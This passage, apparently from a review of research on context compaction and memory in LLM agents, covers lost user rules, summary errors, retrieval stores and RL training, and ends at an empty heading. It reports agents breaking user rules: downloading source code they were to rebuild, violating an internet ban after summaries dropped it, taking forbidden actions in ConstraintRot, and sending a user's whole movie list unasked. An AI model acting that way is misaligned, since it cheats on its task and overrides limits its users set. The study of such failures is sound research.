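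Rules that survive one compaction may also be easier to keep in the next. The first compactor must find them in a history of at least 160,000 tokens, while the next may receive them already listed under a heading for instructions. Some lost rules may also return, because an agent could reread them in its own notes, although Salle and colleagues say that nothing restates a rule once a summary has dropped it. The model judged each summary separately, so a rule that disappeared and returned would count as kept.

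The counts are fairly reliable. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had marked a rule as kept and the researcher had marked it as missing, so the true losses are probably slightly higher than counted.

### Whether lost rules led to cheating

Some agents in these runs cheated, for example by downloading the source code of the program they were supposed to rebuild. Compaction can't be the main cause of Opus's cheating, because in 10 of its 12 runs with a violation, the agent broke a rule before the first compaction, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps.

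In 20 of the OpenAI models' 21 runs with a violation, the first violation came after at least one compaction. In 15 of them, it came after a summary that lacked the broken rule. This timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations, because these models' summaries lacked most of the rules nearly all the time.

Salle and colleagues took the 60 runs with no violation before the first compaction and checked whether agents broke each rule after each summary. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the latest summary lacked it and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) when the summary contained it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations were of the ban on internet access.

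They also rescored runs on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. Runs without a compaction then averaged 0.03 below the mean for their task, and runs with 32 or more averaged 0.28 below it, while the ordinary scores hardly changed with the number of compactions. But the runs with the most compactions were also the longest, so the agent had more time to break a rule.

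### Three and four rounds in a row

The effect is much larger in ConstraintRot, the suite in which agents receive a rule and later a request that would break it. Chen reports that the share of forbidden actions rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

This is more than the 47% in the main experiment for agents that had never received the rule, so losing the rule can't be the whole explanation. The four-round test may have used more vulnerable models or rules. Compaction may also make agents more likely to break the rule than if they had never received it. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 59% of episodes after one compaction and in 37% when it had never had the rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden request look like normal pending work, but each condition had only 27 episodes, so the difference may be due to chance.

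Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tracked 20 constraints through three compactions. Each was mentioned once, in passing, in a simulated 88-turn conversation about a software project. One was to use Python 3.11 and not 3.12, and another was to retry failed requests seven times instead of the usual three. A model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model then summarised the summary along with the new work. Averaged over five repetitions, 91% of the constraints were left after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. If each compaction had lost the same share as the first, 83% would have been left after two and 75% after three, so the later compactions lost a larger share.

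The summaries also became more compressed with each round, which probably explains this. The total compression was 9-fold after the first round, 17-fold after the second and 31-fold after the third. At 31-fold, the original 23,000 characters shrink to about 740, or 37 per constraint if the summary contains nothing else. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of rounds from the effect of the amount of compression. The two also rise together in real sessions, because the history keeps growing while the length of a summary, as Cim and colleagues found, hardly changes.

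Every constraint differed from the usual choice. When a constraint was lost, the model made the usual choice with full confidence and gave no sign that anything was missing. But when Zahn and Chana compacted 2,000 facts about drugs and then asked about some of them, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly and said that it didn't have the information for the rest. Users can discover a missing fact by asking about it, but they have no reason to ask about a rule they assume the agent is following.

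### Errors that each summary adds

Some errors begin in the summary itself. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) studied 667 summaries written with the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, the assistant in the inbox incident. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the summaries and did the tasks, which came from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as messaging and notes. A judge model checked whether each entry in a summary had a source in the results of the agent's actions or in the previous summary.

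| Part of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

In a separate check, 90.6% of the entries without a source were correct, about the same as the 92.2% for the others. An entry that faithfully restated the task instruction could fail the source test, because the instruction did not count as a source.

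Of the decisions and to-dos without a source, 20.5% reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. The average summary contained about four of them, whether it was the first in a run or a later one, because the compactor kept writing new ones as old ones dropped out.

The effects of faulty summary entries could still add up, because the agent acted on them. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any output, three contradicted an output, and four were supported. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes. Each further compaction could introduce another faulty entry, even if the old ones vanish. The sample is small,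 since the 35 runs come from only ten scenarios. Language models traced the causes of the failures.

### Removing entries without a source

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that only Gemini CLI checks its own summaries. Researchers have proposed several ways to stop errors from building up, but each has been tested only by its designers, who measured task success and did not check whether users' rules survived.

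Min and Chen filter the compactor's summaries without changing the compactor itself. Their program splits each summary into entries and looks up related passages in the environment's outputs. The judge model then estimates the probability that each entry came from those outputs or from the previous summary. The program deletes entries below 50% and leaves the others unchanged. The agent continues from the filtered summary, which also becomes the input for the next compaction.

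The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts. OfficeBench is a set of tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Filtered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

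The filter made the agent more consistent in all four settings, though average success over single attempts fell by one point in the last. The judge cost less than 0.2 cents per task, and the agent and compactor used 1 to 8% fewer tokens because the summaries were shorter. But when the compactor's own model did the filtering, the agent was less consistent than with ordinary summaries in three of the four settings.

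This filter could be harmful in a session like Yue's. In the experiments, the user's only instruction stayed in the context word for word, so deleting a restatement of it usually did no damage. In a chat, the harness compacts earlier messages, including instructions such as "ask before deleting". No tool output contains that instruction, so the filter would tend to delete it from the summary. Min and Chen say the filter would have to count earlier user messages as sources in such sessions, but they have not tested this. The filter also accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false entry that gets through once will probably get through again.

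### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

In Slipstream, a judge compares each summary with the steps the agent took while a model was writing it, and the system repairs any summary the judge rejects. The judge rejected 5.4 to 8.5% of summaries in coding and 1.0 to 3.5% in web search. The chance that a run includes a rejected summary grows with the number of compactions. If each coding run has five compactions and the judge rejects 7% of summaries, about 30% of runs will include at least one rejected summary.

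Slipstream depends on errors showing up quickly. Chen and colleagues found that when a compaction error changed the agent's behaviour, the change appeared within three steps in 88% of the coding cases and within two steps in all the search cases. Slipstream's test window averaged 3.7 steps in coding and 2.1 in search. But a rule about deleting files may not matter until hundreds of steps after compaction. If nothing in the window involves the rule, the judge has little basis for rejecting a summary that omits it.

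The judge reads only the summary and the latest steps, and its checks and the repairs together took less than 1% of the running time. A much smaller model judged the summaries nearly as well. Total time fell by 11 to 40% because the agent no longer waited for the summary. However, the Princeton University team ran open models on its own hardware, which had spare capacity to run the compactor alongside the agent. A customer of a model provider would pay separately for the judge's calls and for any repairs.

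### Never compacting a compaction

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, do without summaries altogether. Their program, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for AI, only cuts text and never rewrites it. When the context reaches the threshold, the program treats each part by a fixed rule:

- It keeps the system prompt, the first user message and the latest turns in full.
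- It cuts each passage of the model's written reasoning to 300 characters.
- It shortens each older tool call to the tool's name and main arguments.
- It keeps older tool results of up to 500 characters and drops longer ones.
- It deletes everything left over from the previous compaction.

The last rule prevents errors from building up in the compacted text, because each compaction starts from original messages. It also means that nothing except the system prompt and the first message survives two compactions unless the agent has mentioned it again. Nguyen and colleagues accept this because they think a summary that is mostly right gives the agent no reason to reread its sources. A bare record of a tool call, by contrast, shows the agent what it can fetch again.

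Their longest test used KernelBench, in which an agent rewrites programs for graphics processors to make them faster. Kimi K2.7 had 400 steps for each of 50 problems, with compaction at 128,000 tokens. Some runs exceeded a million tokens, which requires at least seven compactions at that threshold.

| Method | Average speedup | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| CliffCompaction | 3.58× | $8.32 |
| Summaries | 3.47× | $8.10 |
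| Tool-output clearing and summaries | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| Latest turns only | 2.86× | $21.52 |

Ordinary summarisation was only 3% slower than the other method and slightly cheaper, which suggests that errors in chained summaries did not build up badly here. The agent's programs stay on disk, which probably protects it from such errors under either method.

The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where the thresholds were much lower. At a threshold of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of the tasks with CliffCompaction and 55.5% with summaries, compared with 59.2% with its full history. At 8,000 tokens, it solved 50.0% with CliffCompaction and 43.0% with summaries.

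CliffCompaction needs no model call, but its savings depend on the price of cached reads. For the models in these tests, that price was about a sixth to a fifth of the input price. For GLM 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, compacting at 16,000 tokens cut the cost of a task from 55 cents to 27, entirely through fewer cached reads. If cached reads were priced at a fortieth of the input price, as on Fable 5.2, the same token counts would cost about 18 cents without compaction and 19 with it.

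It is also unclear what happens to an instruction the user gives partway through a task. Nguyen and colleagues write that user directives are kept in full for two compaction windows, but their published algorithm has no step for keeping user messages between the first one and the latest turns. The difference wouldn't show in the benchmark results, because the user in those tasks gives only one instruction, at the start.

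### Removing labelled episodes

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, also avoid rewriting the history, but they have the agent mark the start and end of each episode as it works and label the episode as exploration or action. For each action, the agent also lists the explorations it relied on. When the context exceeds its budget, a fixed rule strips the oldest finished action first, since its effects are usually saved in files. The rule can strip an exploration only after every action that relied on it is gone. It never removes a user's message, and if it can't meet the budget without doing so, the system reports the problem.

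This protects late instructions better than CliffCompaction does, but it still uses model-written summaries. At the end of each exploration, the agent writes a description of what it learned, which stays in the context after the rest is removed. A mistake in that description could persist. A wrong label or a missing dependency can also make the rule remove material the agent still needs.

In the main test, one session completed 89 tasks in a row and used 80 million tokens. Semenov and Dorofeev found no measurable loss of accuracy compared with running each task in a separate session. The separate sessions had no earlier history, so the result shows that the leftovers of old tasks did no measurable harm. It leaves open whether the agent could still use something it had learned 50 tasks earlier.

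The method can be expensive because it removes text from the middle of the context, and everything after that text must then be written to the cache again. Once the context stays close to its budget, this can happen at nearly every call. If 40,000 tokens follow the removed text, writing them to the cache again costs 40 cents on Fable 5.2, while reading them from the cache would have cost less than one cent. Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge that in the worst case their method costs more than using no cache.

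## Retrieval from a stored record: how it works and how it performs

When a summary leaves out a detail, an agent can look it up in the history that the harness keeps on disk. Whether it finds the right passage depends partly on how that history is stored.

### Four kinds of store

The simplest store is a plain text log to which the harness appends every message and tool result. The agent can search it for a word or for a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches a set of strings. For example, "born in 19\d\d" matches "born in" followed by any year from 1900 to 1999. In the twelve-message session described earlier, a search for "import failed" might find the line with the customer ID, so the agent wouldn't have to run the import again. But this kind of search matches only characters, so a search for "too long" would miss a line that reads "value exceeds 6 characters", even though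 the two phrases have a similar meaning.

Vector search can find a passage that uses different words. A program cuts the record into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The same model converts the agent's query, and the program ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

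cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The program computes *q* · *d* by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. It then divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose the query "Why did the import fail?" has the vector (3, 4, 0). The numbers in this example are invented, and every vector has a length of 5.

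| Passage | Vector | *q* · *d* | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nightly job stopped because an ID was too long" | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 0.96 |
| "The import runs at two in the morning" | (4, 0, 3) | 12 | 0.48 |
| "The office closes at six" | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

The search returns the right passage even though it contains neither "import" nor "fail".

Vector search has trouble telling apart passages that differ only in a few details. Zahn and Chana give the example of three notes on the cancer drug erlotinib that are identical except for the year, the trial phase and the measured value. Their similarity to one another is above 0.97. In a test with ten groups of four such passages, vector search ranked the correct one first only 20% of the time, no better than a random pick from the group.

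A fact store avoids this by storing each fact under an exact key. In Zahn and Chana's version, a fact consists of a subject, a relation, a value and a source, such as "caching technology, vetoed, Redis" from a team meeting. A hash function turns the subject and relation into the key. When a question arrives, a small model extracts its subject and relation, and the program computes the key and fetches the fact. A larger model then writes the answer. However, a model must first recognise the fact in the conversation, and any fact it misses is never stored.

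An agent can also keep notes in files. Anthropic's engineers describe agents that maintain a to-do list or a file called NOTES.md. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) sets stricter rules for a personal assistant, which may note only lasting facts about its user, reusable procedures and the outcomes of tasks it did for that user. If a stretch of conversation contains none of these, the assistant saves the raw text and moves on. To read its notes, it searches them by pattern and then opens the lines around a match.

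| Store | Decided at writing time | Decided at reading time | What a lookup adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched log | Nothing, since the harness copies everything | Whether to search, and for which pattern | The matching lines |
| Vector index | Where to cut the text, and which embedding model to use | The wording of the query, and how many passages to return | Whole passages, often several thousand tokens |
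| Fact store | Which statements are facts, and the key for each | Which subject and relation to look up | One short fact |
| Notes in files | What to write down, and in which words | Which file to open or search | A file or part of one |

A lookup usually takes an extra model call. With 120,000 tokens in the context of Claude Fable 5.2, re-reading them from the cache costs 2.4 cents, and a 100-token search request costs about half a cent. Writing the results to the cache costs another cent per thousand tokens. A lookup that returns ten 512-token passages therefore costs about 8 cents in total, and one that returns 1,500 tokens of matching lines costs about 4.4 cents, compared with 34 cents for running the import again. Notes the model writes are billed at the output price, so a 500-token note costs about 2.5 cents, whether or not the agent ever reads it.

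### A plain log with pattern search

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, tested how well the simplest of these stores can perform. Their system, GrepMem, is named after grep, a standard program for searching text. The harness summarises the history whenever the context is nearly full, and it also copies everything into a log. After the first compaction, the agent gets a search tool that returns ten matching lines at a time, with the lines around them, and never more than 6,000 characters. The tool can also return just the number of matches. After each summary, the agent sees a note that the full history is searchable.

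The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with a context window of 32,768 tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of five ways of managing the context:

- keeping everything and stopping when the window is full
- clearing old tool results
- summarising
- a design based on MemGPT, with a summary, a notepad, an archive and a search over past messages
- GrepMem

Training rewarded only correct answers, with no separate reward for good summaries or searches.

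The hardest test was ContextBench, in which the agent receives a long stream of records and then answers 24 questions about them. The streams ranged from 33,000 to 968,000 tokens, up to about 30 times the context window. For some questions the agent must give the exact value stored under a key, and for others it must find or count entries in service logs. In the research test, the agent investigates three hard questions in one session. In the last two tests, the agent answers questions about recordings of other agents' work. In one, every agent can search the recording as a file, and in the other, the harness gives the agent the recording piece by piece before the questions begin. The table gives accuracy in percent after training, with the figure before training in parentheses.

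| Method | Exact values | Service logs | Research | Recordings, searchable | Recordings, fed in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.0) | 38.3 (22.4) | 26.6 (26.2) |
| Clear tool results | 20.7 (13.3) | 6.6 (5.5) | 34.8 (18.6) | 44.5 (42.3) | 44.9 (42.1) |
| Summarise | 13.9 (10.9) | 6.6 (6.6) | 38.1 (45.2) | 45.5 (45.5) | 45.2 (41.7) |
| MemGPT-style | 99.9 (95.8) | 50.0 (48.9) | 39.9 (34.4) | 46.4 (45.4) | 45.4 (46.1) |
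| GrepMem | 97.4 (93.9) | 95.3 (75.0) | 46.9 (40.9) | 46.3 (46.9) | 46.1 (45.8) |

On ContextBench, the two agents that could search their history did far better than the two that could only compact it, as the theory predicts. The MemGPT-style agent matched GrepMem on exact values but got only half of the log questions right. Its search tool finds whole messages that contain a given string, which is probably less useful for counting individual lines.

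GrepMem's lead in research is less secure. Before training, the summarising agent was ahead by 4.3 points. Training lowered its score by 7.1 points and raised GrepMem's by 6, which put GrepMem 8.8 points ahead. That gap depends partly on when training stopped, because the summarising agent had scored 42.9% at the previous evaluation during training. The trained GrepMem agent scored only 1.7 points higher than the untrained summarising agent.

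Searching the history made little difference on the recordings. Every agent could already go back to the original when the recording was a searchable file, and when it arrived in pieces, many questions were about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

Yang and colleagues also counted the tokens in all model calls, including repeated reading of the same context.

| Test | Summarise | MemGPT-style | GrepMem |
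|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench | 2.11 million | 8.60 million | 2.51 million |
| Research | 1.15 million | 1.97 million | 1.22 million |
| Recordings, searchable | 0.59 million | 0.67 million | 0.56 million |
| Recordings, fed in pieces | 0.38 million | 1.30 million | 0.87 million |

GrepMem used 19% more tokens than summarising on ContextBench, a small increase for the gain in accuracy. On the recordings fed in pieces, it used 2.3 times as many tokens as summarising because the agent searched about 19 times per recording, and accuracy rose by less than one point. These totals count a token read from cache the same as an output token, so they don't convert directly into cost.

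### Results for a fact store

Zahn and Chana tested their fact store on up to 10,000 invented drug measurements. The fact store and ordinary vector search both answered every question correctly at every size. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given all the facts in its context, answered almost every question correctly until its window filled at about 7,000 facts. For isolated facts with distinct names, the fact store's advantage over a full context is therefore capacity, and it has no advantage over vector search. It did better than vector search only on the near-identical passages, where exact keys raised accuracy from 20% to 100%.

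The fact store also helped with questions that combine two facts, such as finding a drug that acts on two given targets and then reporting its measured value. The model answered 6 of 19 such questions with 500 facts in the context and 15 with the fact store. Most of the failures came from splitting the question up wrongly.

Keys make the store sensitive to wording. When Zahn and Chana phrased questions in unusual ways, 20% of lookups failed because the small model produced a key that didn't match the stored one. They suggest a list of synonyms as a remedy but did not test it. Material from a real project would also be messier, because people contradict themselves and leave the subject of a sentence unstated.

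They put the cost at 0.2 cents per question, compared with 57 cents for reading 7,000 facts in the context, a 252-fold difference. The 57 cents works out at about $3 per million tokens, which appears to be the input price without a cache discount. If cached reads cost a tenth as much and questions came often enough to keep the cache from expiring, the difference would be about 25-fold.

### A saved history that did not help

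Salle and colleagues also let agents search their complete history, which the OpenCode variant saved to a file. This did not improve PaperBench scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, though some of that drop may be due to chance because there were so few runs.

Yang and colleagues trained their agents to search, which substantially improved the results on service logs but does not fully explain the difference. Without this training, the GrepMem agent, a 9-billion-parameter model, still used the search tool well, reaching 94% on exact values and 75% on service logs.

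The tasks are a better explanation. ContextBench requires old details that exist nowhere else, while in PaperBench the agent can reread its own code and the paper. GrepMem's results vary in the same way. With the same model and training, it gained about 80 points where the questions needed exact details and almost nothing where a summary was enough.

The agents also differed in how easily they could detect a gap in their context. A ContextBench question names a key, so if the key is missing from the agent's summary, the agent has a clear signal to search. An agent halfway through a reimplementation gets no such question. Its context may no longer include the reason it rejected an approach, or any sign that there was one. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it by varying the information the agent had about the gap.

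Saving the record could even do harm, possibly because of its length. The harness compacted at about 160,000 tokens, so an agent that read a whole history of that length would soon trigger another compaction. GrepMem's tool prevents this by limiting each result to 6,000 characters.

### Missed searches and wrong results

Suppose a summary of the twelve-message session omits the rule against changing the database schema, but a log preserves it word for word. The agent has no reason to search for "schema", so it widens the column and breaks the rule. Zahn and Chana report that their fact store kept all 20 project constraints from their test of repeated summaries. But an agent about to set a retry limit benefits only if it first looks up the limit in the store. A rule that applies to every action has to stay in the context, for example by being pinned there.

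A notepad that always stays in the context is a partial solution. In the MemGPT-style design, the agent can write up to 4,000 characters into a protected part of the system prompt, and when the context is about 70% full, the harness reminds it to save important information. The rule then survives if the agent recognises it as important, a judgment that summarisers often get wrong.

A search can also return the wrong passage, and the risk grows as the store gets larger. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) measures this effect by leaving the relevant evidence in place and adding irrelevant sessions. Agents become less reliable as sessions are added, and the size of the decline depends on the memory system, the model and the benchmark. A store that works well in its first month may therefore work less well after a year, even if it still holds every record.

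The retrieved passage may also be out of date. A complete log keeps statements that later ones replaced, and GrepMem lists matches from oldest to newest. If a setting has changed twelve times and the tool shows ten matches per page, the current value is on the second page. A fact store can overwrite the old value, but only if the new remark gets the same key. A vector index goes out of date when files change after the program has indexed them. Claude Code avoids this by searching the files directly, but Anthropic's engineers note that searching this way is slower than fetching prepared data.

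Another drawback of complete logs is that they preserve passwords and personal information. Yang and colleagues recommend access controls and limits on how long a system keeps its records.

### Stores that models keep rewriting

Many agents keep a store for use across tasks, and a model revises it as the agent gains experience. These revisions can introduce errors in the same way as summarising a summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which each rewrite states a user's mild preference more strongly, until the agent acts against what the user wanted.

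*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sudden loss of this kind, which it calls context collapse. An agent worked through tasks in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, and a model rewrote the agent's entire file of lessons at each step. At step 60 the file had 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no lessons. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

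Their own system, ACE, stores lessons as separate entries and never rewrites the whole file. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model proposes small additions and corrections, ordinary code merges them into the file, and a similarity check removes duplicates. ACE beat the other methods in their comparison by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks.

Later work suggests that separate entries do not fully solve the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested seven memory systems, including ACE, and each got worse after an initial peak in at least one setting. Their clearest experiment used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any stored lessons. When the model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles and repeatedly updated them, its accuracy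 fell from 100% to 54%, but it stayed at 100% when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once. A larger repeat, with 33 puzzles and ten runs, gives a steadier estimate, with average accuracy of 58.5% without lessons and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

Stronger models can also get worse when they manage their own lessons. In a test of coding agents over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 went from 78% without lessons to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18%, ten points below where it started. Compared with their starting scores, two models ended worse and one ended better. This comparison is more reliable than one with the peak, which is the best of several noisy measurements.

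To find out which part of the updating does the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each step.

| What the model does at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but doesn't edit them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and doesn't see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
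| Writes no lessons and keeps the original examples | 76.6% |

They regard editing lessons in place as the most harmful step, but the table suggests that the influence of earlier lessons on later ones matters at least as much. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points when the model could only add lessons, and hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20 points. The original examples still gave the best result.

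### Stored mistakes that agents repeat

Original records can also give bad results, because they can include the agent's mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task resembles a stored one, the agent tends to copy the stored solution, right or wrong. The new attempt then goes into the store and can mislead the agent again. The agents in the study mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The next table gives their success rates with different rules for what to store.

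| What the agent stores | Questions about hospital records | Planning a car's path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Attempts that match the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new. The best rule for choosing what to store requires the correct answers, which an agent in real use seldom has, and the model's approval was an unreliable substitute in the driving task. The quality of the stored records also explains an apparent conflict with the puzzle experiments, in which original records worked best. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose records known to be useful, such as correct solutions, while Xiong and colleagues let the agents store their own errors. Xiong and colleagues also found that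 some old records kept misleading agents on tasks that only looked similar, and that deleting records with a poor history helped.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistake can return after someone deletes it. A wrong rule in the store leads the agent to take a wrong action, which is then recorded in the store. A model that later looks for lessons in the records may derive the same rule again. The paper reports links between old and new rules that fit this account but don't prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

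They propose storing the records and their outcomes, but writing any guidance afresh for each task and discarding it afterwards. They compared the same kind of guidance with and without storage in four combinations of model and benchmark, and discarding it worked better in all four. On a set of simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout gained 28 points, rising from 26.7% to 54.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already succeeded more than 90% of the time, gained only 3.3. Across nine settings, their full system averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for storing only the records and 49.0% for storing only the derived rules. The full system also needed the fewest model calls on average, because it could use the records directly when guidance wasn't worth the extra call.

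### What LongMemEval and LoCoMo measure

Developers of memory systems usually report scores on two benchmarks of recall from conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo has questions about facts in long conversations that run over many sessions. Some questions need one fact, some combine several, and others concern dates or draw on general knowledge. There are also questions that the conversation doesn't answer, but *Leto* (2026) explains that evaluations often leave these out, which reduces the set to 1,540. LongMemEval has 500 questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. Thirty of them have no answer in the chats, to test whether the system says that it doesn't know.

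Published scores on LoCoMo vary widely. The table combines figures from *Beyond Recall* (2026), *TEM* (2026) and *Agent Zero Memory* (2026). The last two papers present their own memory systems.

| System | LoCoMo score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Best retrieval method in the original LoCoMo paper | 41.4 | People scored 87.9 |
| Mem0, 2025 paper | 66.9 | GPT-4o-mini answers |
| Mem0, later version | 91.6 | Reported by Mem0 |
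| Letta | 74.0 | GPT-4o-mini answers |
| Zep | 75.1 | Mem0 publicly disputed an earlier claim of 84 |
| Agent Zero Memory | 93.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 answers |
| TEM-Hybrid | 35.8–37.5 | Qwen3.5-9B answers, strict judge |

These numbers cannot be used to rank the systems, as *TEM* warns. Different models write the answers, and the scoring rules differ. Some evaluations count words shared with a reference answer, while others ask a language model, which can be strict or lenient, whether the answer is right. *MemMachine* (2026) reports both kinds of score and uses several answering models for a single memory system. For the same reasons, a score above 87.9 does not show that a system remembers conversations better than people do.

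The choice of answering model can matter as much as the memory system. On LongMemEval, Zep scored 63.8% with GPT-4o-mini and 71.2% with GPT-4o. *Agent Zero Memory* compares its own 95.6% with Zep's 71.2%, so at least part of that lead may come from newer models. Its lead over the next-best system is 0.73 points, or about four questions out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

Some 2026 evaluations hold more of these conditions fixed. *Leto* compares Mem0, LangMem, Hindsight, Letta, Zep and Memobase with a plain vector search and with the full history in the context. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) uses GPT-6 Luna to build every store and answer every LoCoMo question, with the same judge throughout. Both papers also test a system of their own, so neither is an independent test. The GPT-6 Luna comparison may also be uneven despite the shared model, because the paper's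 own system could search for up to 20 turns per question, while rivals such as Mem0 fetched a fixed number of memories.

The benchmarks also cover only part of what a working agent needs from its memory. *Leto* could fit the full history in GPT-4o-mini's 128,000-token context window, so a current model with a million-token window may not need a memory system for these questions. Every question also indicates what to look for. A system could score 100% on both benchmarks and still let an agent break the rule against changing the database schema, because nobody asked it about that rule.

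## Training models to compact their own context

Most of the compactors described so far were models prompted to summarize, without special training. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write better summaries and to work from them. The model attempts many tasks, and a program scores each attempt. The program then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

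### Why summaries are hard to score

A run with *K* compactions has *K* + 1 stretches of work, and each one after the first starts from a summary. The score comes only at the end, when a program tests the code or a judge checks the answer. A summary affects that score only through the agent's later actions, which also depend on the agent's skill, luck and any further summaries. If a summary omits an error message but the agent finds the message again and solves the task, training makes that poor summary more likely. Good summaries should lead to success more often over many runs, but the score from any single run is a noisy measure of a summary's quality. Researchers call the difficulty of working out how much each summary contributed to the score the credit assignment problem.

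The simplest solution gives every token in a run the same credit. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model does several runs of each task. A run's credit, called its advantage, is its score minus the average score of those runs, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. If two of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the two successful runs gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the others gets −0.58.

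*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train web-search agents. It split each run at its summaries and gave every part the advantage of the whole run. A separate model, which this training did not change, wrote the summaries, so the agent learned only to work from summaries and collect material for them. On three sets of hard questions, adding summaries raised accuracy by an average of 4.5% before the training, and the training added another 8.2%. In SUPO, another 2025 method, the agent writes its own summaries and learns to do this jointly with tool use (*ContextPilot*, 2026).

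### How CompactionRL assigns credit

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also trains the agent and its summaries together, but assigns credit differently. Its harness starts a compaction when fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context budget remain, or at about 70,000 tokens for a budget of 80,000. The model in training writes the summary. The agent then continues with the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word, and it can compact up to three times per run. According to the published formula, the new context leaves out the user's original message, so the summary has to restate the task. However, the template for judging summaries lists the original prompt as part of the new context.

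The score depends only on whether the run solved the task. Li and colleagues chose not to score the summaries separately, because a hand-designed measure might miss details that matter later. They use a second model, the critic, to estimate the expected score from the context at each point, instead of comparing runs within a group. This accounts for each stretch of work starting from a different summary. The model being trained makes only one attempt at each task, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest run in a group.

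CompactionRL makes two corrections for the way compaction splits a run into segments. The first is to average over tokens rather than segments, so that each token counts equally. A run with three compactions has seven segments (four of work and three summaries), while a run without compaction has one, so averaging over segments would make the first run count seven times as much as the second.

The other correction concerns time. Training usually gives less credit to tokens that are further from the final score. If a program processes each segment separately and places the score at its end, an early summary seems to lead straight to success. CompactionRL therefore multiplies each token's advantage by

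(*γλ*)ᴺ

where *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments and *γλ* is a number slightly below 1. At *γλ* = 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 more tokens keeps 37% of its credit. This is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to process the segments in sequence. It also means that training teaches the model least about the earliest summaries, although information they lose is missing for the longest.

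### CompactionRL's results

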